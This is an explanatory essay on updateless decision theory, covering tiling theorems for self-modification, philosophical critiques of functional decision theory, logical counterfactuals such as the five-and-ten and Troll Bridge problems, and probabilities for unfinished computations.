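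Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. They want a theorem that fits what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle: an agent should be able to trust a later decision-maker without being able to predict its choices. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it picks one action at a time and is uncertain about the others.

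In the red and green buttons example, though, UDT 1.0 can have a reason to modify itself. Suppose that on the first occasion the agent thinks it has a 20% chance of pressing green on the second. Pressing green is then worth $2 and pressing red $4. If it could press green now and rewire itself to press green next time, it would be sure of $10. The second theorem excludes such cases by also assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then for every observation the agent must judge the action that π assigns to be at least as good as the action it actually takes.

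The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself. By Policy Coordination, the action that this effective version assigns to the observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one. But that action modifies nothing, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues object that the result depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, and its way of making decisions does not justify that opinion.

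In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own procedure. When the agent observes o, a self-modifying action can now force the agent's response to only one other observation, o′.

1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and also being an agent that takes the forced action at o′. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That pair of actions cannot be worth more than the best possible pair.
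3. The best pair is worth no more than the best current action combined with "whatever action the best pair assigns to o′". This is the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that this unnamed action is also the one that looks best at o′ when considered alone (Action Coordination).
5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, and so that it will take the action that looks best at o′ (Knowledge of Decision Procedure). It can therefore drop the condition about o′, which leaves only the value of its best current action.

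Rewiring is therefore never strictly better than the best ordinary action. The agent needs to know only how it will decide at o′, not what it will do there, so the result comes much closer to satisfying the Vingean Principle.

Faith in Joint Argmax is the weak point. Suppose an agent expects $6 if it takes action A at o′ and $5 if it takes action B, whatever it does now. It has not worked out which one its procedure will select, and it gives each a 50% chance. If the selection gives it no other information, the agent values "whatever I select" at $5.50 and would rather rewire itself to take A. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to value "whatever I select" at $6 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean Principle, and later work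 has tried to weaken it.

Demski and colleagues also have reservations about the limit on self-modification, which they call severe, and about the proof's nested expectations, which require a probability distribution to describe itself. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework that allows such self-reference without contradiction, but no real computer could run it. Demski and colleagues trace both the self-reference and the strength of Faith in Joint Argmax to computational uncertainty.

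### Decisions with different correlations

Fine-Grained Fairness is open to dispute as well. In a discussion with Demski in 2024, before the theorems appeared, a critic argued that UDT probably does not tile, because a later decision may be correlated with different facts than an earlier act of self-modification. The critic was extending an argument about EDT agents by Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*

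This example adapts Finnveden's figures to UDT. Tomorrow, Alice and Bob will each decide whether to pay $1 so that the other receives $10. Suppose that by Alice's prior, her paying tomorrow raises the chance that Bob pays by 50 percentage points, because they will reason alike. Paying is then worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 more than refusing, so under UDT she should pay. Today she can rewire herself to refuse. If nothing Bob does is correlated with today's decision, rewiring saves her $1 and costs her nothing, so under UDT she should rewire herself.

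The case violates Fine-Grained Fairness, so it does not refute the third theorem. Alice gets bad news about Bob from being an agent that refuses tomorrow, but not from rewiring herself to refuse. The example also depends on Finnveden's stipulation that neither Alice nor Bob can observe or predict the other. If Bob could see that Alice had made herself refuse, she could lose his $10.

Demski answered that every tiling result depends on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when UDT tiles than whether it does. For UDT to tile, outcomes should depend on which policy an agent carries out, and not on how or when the agent settles on it. The critic thought this a big assumption. A person who decides how to program an AI system is presumably correlated with other people, while a far more capable system that makes the same decision a thousand years later would be correlated mostly with others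 like itself. Demski granted that UDT may need to be generalized, but expected that any successor would still need an assumption that rules out this counterexample. The assumption is plausible when others respond to an accurate prediction of the agent's behaviour, but much harder to defend when the only link between two agents is that they think alike.

### Acts known to be worse

A theory can recommend its own adoption and still be wrong, and some philosophers think that this whole family of theories recommends plainly irrational acts. They have mostly criticized functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent following FDT asks what would happen if the function it uses to make decisions had a different output. UDT recommends the same acts as FDT in the cases below.

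In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who has committed a ruinous indiscretion and can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. Judged by the prior, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer seldom threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, the blackmailer must threaten fewer than about one in a million of them, and the person in Schwarz's example is one of those few.

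*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it simulated the agent and predicted that the agent would take the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will respond to its choice. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box.

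A policy of taking the left box carries a 1 in 10^24 chance of death, and a policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time. Taking the left box is the better policy unless death is worse for the agent than losing $10^26. This assumes that the simulated agent sees a bomb too. As a commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out, if the simulated agent sees an empty box, the real agent's response to a bomb doesn't affect the prediction, and UDT also implies that the real agent should take the right box.

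MacAskill derives a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, from the case: an agent that is certain of the outcome of every option should choose the one with the highest utility. Anyone who accepts this must also refuse to pay Omega after heads. So the principle expresses the disagreement clearly but gives a defender of UDT no new reason to abandon it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict on the blackmail case from neutral premises.

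Defenders of FDT reply that agents who follow it end up richer. According to Schwarz, this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. Those who refuse do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of person gets blackmailed. That is the right comparison for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but even the engineer should avoid FDT in a world that punishes its followers. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with different desires. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying would also refuse.

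MacAskill takes the distinction further and suggests that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. Those two theories are criteria for which acts are right, whereas the argument from riches concerns which procedure an agent should follow. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win relies on rules of thumb. On this view, it can be best to be someone who cooperates and still be right to defect when the choice arises. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough heuristics. He also considers the claim that FDT wins on all "fair" problems weak as long as nobody has defined "fair".

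### Putting an agent into the problem

In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski replied that UDT has a clear standard, which is expected utility under the prior of the decision problem. MacAskill had rejected this standard with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both and found hummus better. The prior seems to favor avocado. Demski answered that the best policy under that same prior is to eat whichever sandwich turns out to taste better, so UDT also recommends hummus.

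Demski also argued that a decision problem should include a definite way for agents to get into it. A story that begins with a bomb in the box leaves out how the bomb got there, and the predictor's error rate means that the agent could have been in other situations.

In February 2026 Demski developed this reply into an argument against the view that UDT and its rivals answer different questions. Philosophers usually describe a choice by the agent's current beliefs and available actions, and Demski calls this description a decision-point. Demski defines a decision problem as something that takes a decision procedure as input. The problem can query the procedure at one or more decision-points but cannot read its source code, and it returns what happened and how much utility the agent received. The test is fair only if the beliefs supplied to the procedure match what happens when that procedure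 is in use, and Demski calls a problem that meets this condition calibrated.

This requirement disqualifies some famous cases. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. CDT recommends smoking, so an agent that knows it follows CDT will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. Its smoking is therefore not evidence of cancer, and the statistics in the story do not apply to it. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes meets the requirement, because one can work out what any procedure would do on seeing a full box, fill the box accordingly, and then let the procedure choose.

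Counterfactual mugging also passes, because we can check what any procedure does on heads, however the coin lands, and procedures that pay do better on average. Demski concludes that UDT is the best theory for problems of this kind, and that it competes directly with CDT and EDT. Another argument is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not make those decisions work against each other.

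The conclusion depends on when the agent's beliefs must be accurate. One condition lets a predictor ask what the agent would do if it saw something that never happens. A stricter condition requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even inside the predictor's hypothetical question, so an agent that seems to see a full box must allow for the possibility that the situation is imaginary. This favors updating, because the agent then has all the information it needs to choose well by its current beliefs. Demski prefers the looser condition as more general, but is open to the idea that the two can express the same problems.

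Demski also judges procedures by their average results over the whole problem. A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs could accept Demski's account of how to construct a decision problem and still deny that this average determines which act is right once the agent knows about the bomb. Demski has a good case that the bomb story is incomplete without the other ways it could have gone, but it is less clear that an agent who knows what happened has to give those alternatives any weight.

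Demski concedes that UDT has a disadvantage that its rivals avoid. CDT and EDT need only the information in the decision-point, which for CDT must include information about causes. UDT also needs the prior, which the problem does not supply. Suppose that an agent hears "heads" and is certain that it is true. If the coin was fair, a policy of paying was worth $45. If the coin had a 95% chance of landing heads, the policy was worth 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50, and an agent following UDT refuses. The agent's current beliefs about how the coin landed are the same in both cases. For every calibrated problem, some version of UDT does best, but no single version does best in all of them, because someone has to supply the right prior each time. Demski regards the choice of prior, including which mathematical truths it should already contain, as one of the main philosophical questions for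 supporters of UDT.

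## How can an agent evaluate actions it will not take?

Even with the right prior, an agent following UDT has to work out what would follow if its program, S, returned one output rather than another. But S is deterministic, so it can return only one output for a given input. The claim that it returns any other is false in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5. A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a computation had a result that it does not have. Even a UDT agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem relies on such a statement, because it has to compare the $1 million with the $1,000 it would have received for taking both.

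Neither conditional probability nor ordinary logic gives a useful evaluation of an action that the agent will not take. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the agent is certain not to take the action, the ratio is 0/0. Ordinary logic counts "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so when A is false the statement is true for every B. For an agent that takes one box, "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000" is true, but so is "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion dollars". Logicians call a closely related fact, that anything follows from a contradiction, the principle of explosion.

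People still seem able to tell good statements of this kind from bad ones. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes examples from the theory of computation. No program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true under all interpretations. Jenny argues that "if a program could do this, a program could also decide which programs eventually halt" is true, but "if a program could do this, a program could also decide every truth of arithmetic" is false. The orthodox view in philosophy counts both as true because they start from something impossible. If Jenny is right, logical counterfactuals can be meaningful, but an agent still needs a way to calculate with them.

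Dai left this task to a "mathematical intuition" that he did not specify. Ambient decision theory, a variant of UDT described on LessWrong, uses first-order logic instead.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a simple version. The agent has the source code of its own program, A, and of the environment, E, which returns an outcome. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about what programs return. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it goes through its actions and takes the first action a for which PA proves

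A() = a → E() = o.

If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes the first action on its list.

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 3. It finds none, because the copy will take the same action as the agent. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, since any proof about the outcome already covers the copy's action.

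The search has no time limit, so the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build an agent that makes it. Researchers have also written this kind of procedure in provability logic, a form of modal logic in which □ means "it is provable that". They call the result modal UDT.

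The procedure can go wrong when someone uses it to evaluate a different program. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Medium, and therefore proves that if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3. A procedure that considers Medium before High will then pick Medium as the program's best action. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program counts as an agent, or whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count too.

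This doesn't happen when the agent evaluates its own actions. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which is impossible if PA is consistent, or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, so a spurious proof can't lead it to a worse outcome. Spurious proofs may still harm an agent that uses its proofs differently.

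### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. The universe, U, pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. One would expect the agent never to find a reason to take the five, yet if it searches for long enough it always does.

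The explanation is Löb's theorem, which also stood in the way of the early work on tiling. According to the theorem, a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. In symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
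2. The agent, if it searches for long enough, finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is a conditional with a false condition, which makes it true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. This conclusion follows from the source code of the agent and the universe, so PA can prove it.
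6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but P is true only because the agent does not take the ten. Searching longer doesn't help the agent, because a longer search lets it find the proof.

The agent above takes the ten by default and needs a proof to take the five. Another agent could accept the first proof it finds about what both actions pay, then take the action that pays more. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs are easy to prove in such a simple universe. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. In a complicated universe, the agent may find a spurious proof before it finds a proof of the true payoffs.

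Another suggestion is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This uncertainty avoids dividing by zero but does not make the agent's expectations sensible. Suppose an agent would take the ten only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and such damage would cost it $20 in other ways. Conditional on taking the ten, it expects to end up with $10 − $20 = −$10, so it prefers the five. Taking the ten would not cause the damage, but conditioning treats the action as evidence of whatever might have caused it.

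### Doing what one can prove one will not do

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev published a fix in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea he developed with Nesov. The agent follows three steps.

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

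The first step, now known as the chicken rule, makes the agent take any action that PA proves it will not take. If PA proves only truths, this step is never triggered, because any such proof would lead the agent to make its conclusion false. The rule also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. PA can prove that taking the ten pays $10. If it also proved that taking the ten pays nothing, it would follow that the agent does not take the ten, and the rule would then make the agent take it.

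Slepnev applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. PA proves from the universe's source code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If PA also proved a different amount for either action, the chicken rule would make the agent take that action, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore compares the right amounts and takes one box.

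The repair needs the halting oracle, and step 2 fails if PA cannot prove a definite utility for every action. This can happen when the environment involves chance or when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent will do. Slepnev had no good solution even for a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs.

The repair also did not explain which logical counterfactuals are sensible. One commenter proposed ignoring any conditional whose shortest proof works by disproving its antecedent. Slepnev replied that someone could tweak the formal system to make chosen proofs longer, so the agent's good behaviour would depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs.

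There is also a proof that modal UDT is optimal in a certain sense, but *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that the proof is about whether a different agent would have done better in the same situation, not whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. A mathematician outside the problem can swap one agent for another, but an agent inside it has only its own program to reason about.

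### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule allows a different failure, which Demski describes in *Troll Bridge* and credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge to reach its destination, which is worth 10, or stay on its side, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. An agent that relies on proofs then proves that the bridge will blow up if it crosses.

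Not crossing is defensible for such an agent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, when one would expect it to be unsure.

The problem is clearer in a version with probabilities. The agent follows EDT and gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. To avoid dividing by zero, it uses a chicken rule under which it crosses if it gives probability 0 to crossing and stays if it gives probability 0 to staying. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can reason as follows.

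1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross.
2. I am certain of whatever I can prove, so crossing cannot have looked better than staying. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

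The agent does not cross. If it would otherwise have been 99% confident of crossing for a good reason, crossing would have been worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. But the agent never weighs the risk, because it is certain that crossing leads to the worst outcome. It would still refuse if the explosion left it only 0.000001 worse off than staying.

Demski argues that this happens even if the agent is not logically omniscient, as long as it trusts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. This is awkward for UDT, because replacing proofs with probabilities was supposed to get around Löb's theorem.

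One commenter thought the agent reasoned sensibly in refusing to cross, because it would cross only if something had gone wrong with its logic. Demski compared the decision to choosing a chess move, in which a player should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, the player might reason in a circle, avoiding the move because it looks mad when it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

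In Troll Bridge, the agent treats crossing as a symptom of bad logic, a mistake similar to the one EDT makes in the smoking lesion problem when it treats smoking as a symptom of the lesion. Demski sees a catch-22, because agents need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule also makes this argument work. Perhaps a full account of logical counterfactuals would make the rule unnecessary. Demski also considers that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents may always be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

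### Learning from exploration

An agent might instead learn from experience what its actions lead to. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant explains why this is difficult even for an agent with a good way of handling computational uncertainty. The agent uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by simulating a betting market. It faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and each time takes the bill with the higher expected payoff according to the market. It may take the five forever instead of learning to take the ten, as it should.

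Garrabrant imagines a trader who starts with most of the money in the market. The trader bets that taking the five will pay $5, and that taking the ten will pay less than that. Each bet is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent does not take that action. The agent believes the trader and takes the five. The trader's bet on the five is accurate and its bet on the ten is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. A logical inductor guarantees that no efficient strategy can exploit it without limit, but nobody can profit from correcting its belief about the ten while the agent never takes the ten, because the market cancels every bet on that action.

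This is a worst-case example, and its simplicity allows another solution. A commenter pointed out that the payoffs are easy to prove, so the agent would take the ten if the market gave probability 1 to everything already proved. This solution does not help when the agent cannot prove the payoffs in the time it has, which is when one would want a logical inductor.

Garrabrant considers epsilon-exploration, which forces the agent to take each action with some small probability ε. The trader loses money whenever the agent takes the ten, so the agent eventually learns to take the ten except when it is exploring. It isn't enough for the market to assign some probability to the agent taking the ten, because the conditional bets count only if the agent actually takes it.

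Exploration is dangerous if some actions are disastrous. With ε = 1/1,000, an agent that makes a million decisions will deliberately take the worst available action about a thousand times. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

But an action may have different consequences when it is unpredictable than when others can see it coming. Suppose a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent adds $100 if it expects the agent to take the five. An agent that reliably takes the five gets $105, and one that reliably takes the ten gets $10. When the agent explores, the predictor's forecast is the same whichever bill the agent picks, so taking the ten is always $5 better. The agent learns to take the ten and misses the $100. Similarly, an exploring agent learns to defect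 in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

*Embedded Agency* describes someone applying for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who is an excellent judge of character might not foresee a single random theft, so the guard could profit from it, but the interviewer would never hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

Exploration does not get an agent safely across Troll Bridge either. The troll counts random exploration as a dumb reason, so it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent with a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. A simpler learning agent that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing if it initially expects the bridge to be safe.

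### Graphs, proofs and conditional probabilities

CDT separates an action from its causes. The version that uses causal graphs represents the action as a node, cuts the links from its causes, sets the node to the action under consideration and follows the effects. This avoids the cosmic ray problem, because setting the node to "take the ten" implies nothing about the agent's circuits. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a similar method for UDT, in which the graph has an extra node for the output of the agent's algorithm, with links to everything that depends on it. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, this node determines both players' actions, so setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate.

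Drawing the graph is the difficult part. The agent has to recognize its own algorithm even if someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it. It must also represent partial copies. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. The agent can calculate these values only if the graph already separates the link between the players from the opponent's random deviations.

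A graph must also specify which mathematical facts to hold fixed. Suppose an agent's program cooperates if the 10^100th digit of pi is even and defects if it is odd. If the digit is in fact even, then had the agent defected, either the digit would have been odd or the program would have broken its own rule. If another player's program consults the same digit, which of these we suppose determines whether that player would also have acted differently. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such an impossible supposition, and that they list this as the main open question for their theory.

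Proof search and conditioning do not need a graph. A proof can identify a copy of the agent however differently its code is written, and conditional probabilities can capture partial links without a separate node for each. But neither method cuts the action off from its causes, so both let the action count as evidence that something is wrong with the agent. Graphs avoid this only because someone has already decided what depends on what, which is what the agent needs to find out.

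Demski has suggested treating conditional probability as basic, as some philosophers do, instead of defining P(B | A) as a ratio. The agent could then have a definite expectation about an action to which it gives probability 0. Demski thinks a theory similar to EDT could solve both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge this way. The agent would still need a reason to have sensible expectations about such actions.

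Demski made this suggestion in reply to Jessica Taylor, who argues in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals is possible, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually runs into a contradiction. Taylor considers a robot that reads its own source code, "A", and then takes action X. If it had taken Y instead, Taylor proposes, its code would have been something else, perhaps "B", and it would have read "B". This makes the imagined world consistent, but possibly very unlike the real one. Demski's example is an agent that has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. If its code made it go right despite this experience, it might be in a world where going right pays $100, and the payoffs in that world are no guide to the agent's real choice.

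### Dependence relative to an observer

Dai treated links between programs' decisions as a well-defined mathematical matter, but they arguably depend on who is estimating them. Suppose Alice and Bob can again each pay $1 to give the other $10. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will pay if she pays, and a 30% chance if she refuses. By her estimates, paying is worth −$1 + 0.6 × $10 = $5 more to her than refusing. Carol knows as much as Alice about the two of them but puts the chances at 90% and 85%. By Carol's estimates, the difference is −$1 + 0.05 × $10 = −$0.50, so Alice should refuse.

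Suppose that Alice and Bob both pay. This supports the 90% estimate, on which Alice and Carol agreed. Alice and Carol disagreed about what Bob would have done if Alice had refused, and no further calculation can settle that, because her program does not return a refusal. An observer who had already run both programs would see two fixed outputs and no dependence between them. On this view, one computation depends on another only relative to someone who has not finished working them out.

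Taylor says a similar relativism follows from denying that there are facts about what would have happened. What is undetermined for one agent may be determined for another, so one can't easily judge whether the other chose well. The problem is more serious for agents that rely on thinking alike to cooperate. If they estimate the links between their decisions differently, they may fail to cooperate, and more evidence may not bring their estimates together.

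One reply is that an agent can use estimates that are relative to an observer. A probability of 1/10 for an uncomputed digit of pi is also relative to what someone has calculated, but it is still a sensible basis for a bet. Alice and Carol presumably got their figures from general methods of predicting what programs do. They can test those methods on other programs whose outputs they can check, and then apply the one with the better record to Alice and Bob.

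This is a reasonable way to settle their disagreement, but it assumes a method that works where they can test it will also work where they can't. Garrabrant's wealthy trader has a perfect record on the actions the agent takes and is wrong about the others. A good record therefore has to include cases where similar agents acted differently.

*Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* defines a supposition about a program's output as valid for a reasoner as long as that reasoner does not know it is false. An agent can therefore consider taking either bill while it deliberates, but it has to finish comparing them before it works out which one it will take.

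Demski and Garrabrant accept that there may be no "correct" logical counterfactuals, but they do not think calling them subjective solves the problem, because intelligent agents somehow make decisions anyway. A person who is sure to take the $10 may imagine that she would take the $5 only in some absurd situation, such as having gone blind, and she will still take the $10. A formal agent can be equally wrong about what taking the $10 would involve, and so take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people are doing something that theorists do not yet understand.

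## How can an agent assign probabilities to computations it has not finished?

However an agent compares its actions, it has to estimate what programs return before it has run them. Standard probability theory doesn't allow such estimates, because it assumes logical omniscience. No program can be logically omniscient about all of arithmetic, even with no limit on how long it takes over each answer, so faster computers would not be enough to make real agents meet this assumption.

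### Why no program can be fully coherent

Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with every logical relation between the statements they cover, so every theorem has probability 1 and every statement that contradicts the theorems has probability 0. If a program always finished and assigned such probabilities to every sentence that PA can prove or refute, someone could write a second program, D, that uses the first to find the probability of "D returns 0". D would return 1 if this probability is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

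D always finishes, so PA can prove what D returns by following the run step by step. If the first program gives "D returns 0" a probability of at least 1/2, D returns 1 and PA refutes the sentence, so the probability should have been 0. If the probability is below 1/2, D returns 0 and PA proves the sentence, so the probability should have been 1. The first program is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist if PA is consistent.

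In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to derive a similar result, that an agent's probabilities must either be impossible for any program to calculate or conflict with something provable. An agent with limited time might prefer probabilities it can calculate, despite the conflict. It could start with a computable prior over mathematical claims and condition on each claim it proves, hoping to become more consistent. But conditioning is reliable only when the prior includes a correct hypothesis, and no hypothesis in this prior fits all the theorems. As the agent proves more, its probabilities can swing back and forth forever. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a carefully chosen prior might work in a narrow area of mathematics.

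Reasonable requirements can also conflict with one another. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) takes an example from Gödel, the claim that for every n, at least one digit of pi between the nth and the n²th is not 0. Gödel thought the probability of this claim approaches 1 as people check it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate such a probability, or find the n at which it passes 0.999.

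The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should become certain of a general claim as it checks more and more of the instances. According to *Logical Induction*, Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate a belief state that meets this demand, is never certain of anything without proof, and is at least weakly coherent. A theory of computational uncertainty that a program can approximate must therefore drop at least one of these three conditions.

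### When the bookmaker has computed more

The best-known argument for coherence concerns betting. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to a digit being even and 0.5 to its being odd. It is then willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is odd. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever the digit is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that rational probabilities should not expose an agent to a Dutch book, and that only coherent probabilities avoid this.

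The Dutch book argument is too strict for mathematical claims. An agent that gives probability 1/10 to the 87,653rd digit of pi being a 7 is willing to pay or accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, there is no consistent description of the world in which the ticket pays, so an agent that buys it is certain to lose 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, an agent that sells the ticket is certain to lose 90 cents. By de Finetti's standard, both bets are Dutch books. As the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from Dutch books.

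If a prize is in one of three boxes and a player gives each box a probability of 1/3, someone who has looked inside can win money from the player. Nobody would call the player irrational, since the prize could have been in another box and the same bets would then have paid off. A bookmaker who has calculated a digit of pi has much the same advantage, which is better information. The similarity is easy to miss because a Dutch book is defined as a set of bets that loses money in every consistent description of the world, and no consistent description gives pi a different digit.

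The agent that gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 made a mistake, because it loses even to a bookmaker who doesn't know the digit. The agent that said 1/10 loses only to someone who has calculated it. A useful Dutch book argument for limited reasoners should count against the first agent but not the second, so it has to restrict how much the bookmaker can compute.

### Earlier attempts

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thought alone, as when a chess player revises an estimate of a position by thinking about it.

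In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, they would have to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than they could win. Savage wanted a theory that took the effort of thinking into account, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

The philosopher Ian Hacking responded in the same journal issue by tying coherence to what a person has worked out. He required B to be at least as probable as A only once the person knows that A implies B. Someone who has not calculated the digit may then assign probability 1/10 to its being 7, and must change this to 0 or 1 after calculating it. But Hacking's rule does not determine the probability before the calculation. It permits 9/10 as well as 1/10, provided that the person's other probabilities are consistent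 with it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* makes this objection to all proposals that relax the coherence requirement only until someone finds a proof.

The same difficulty appeared in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and this counted strongly in favor of the new theory. But if an agent is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1, and conditioning on E leaves the probability of any hypothesis H unchanged. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that scientists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the orbit. An agent can learn this only if it is not already logically omniscient.

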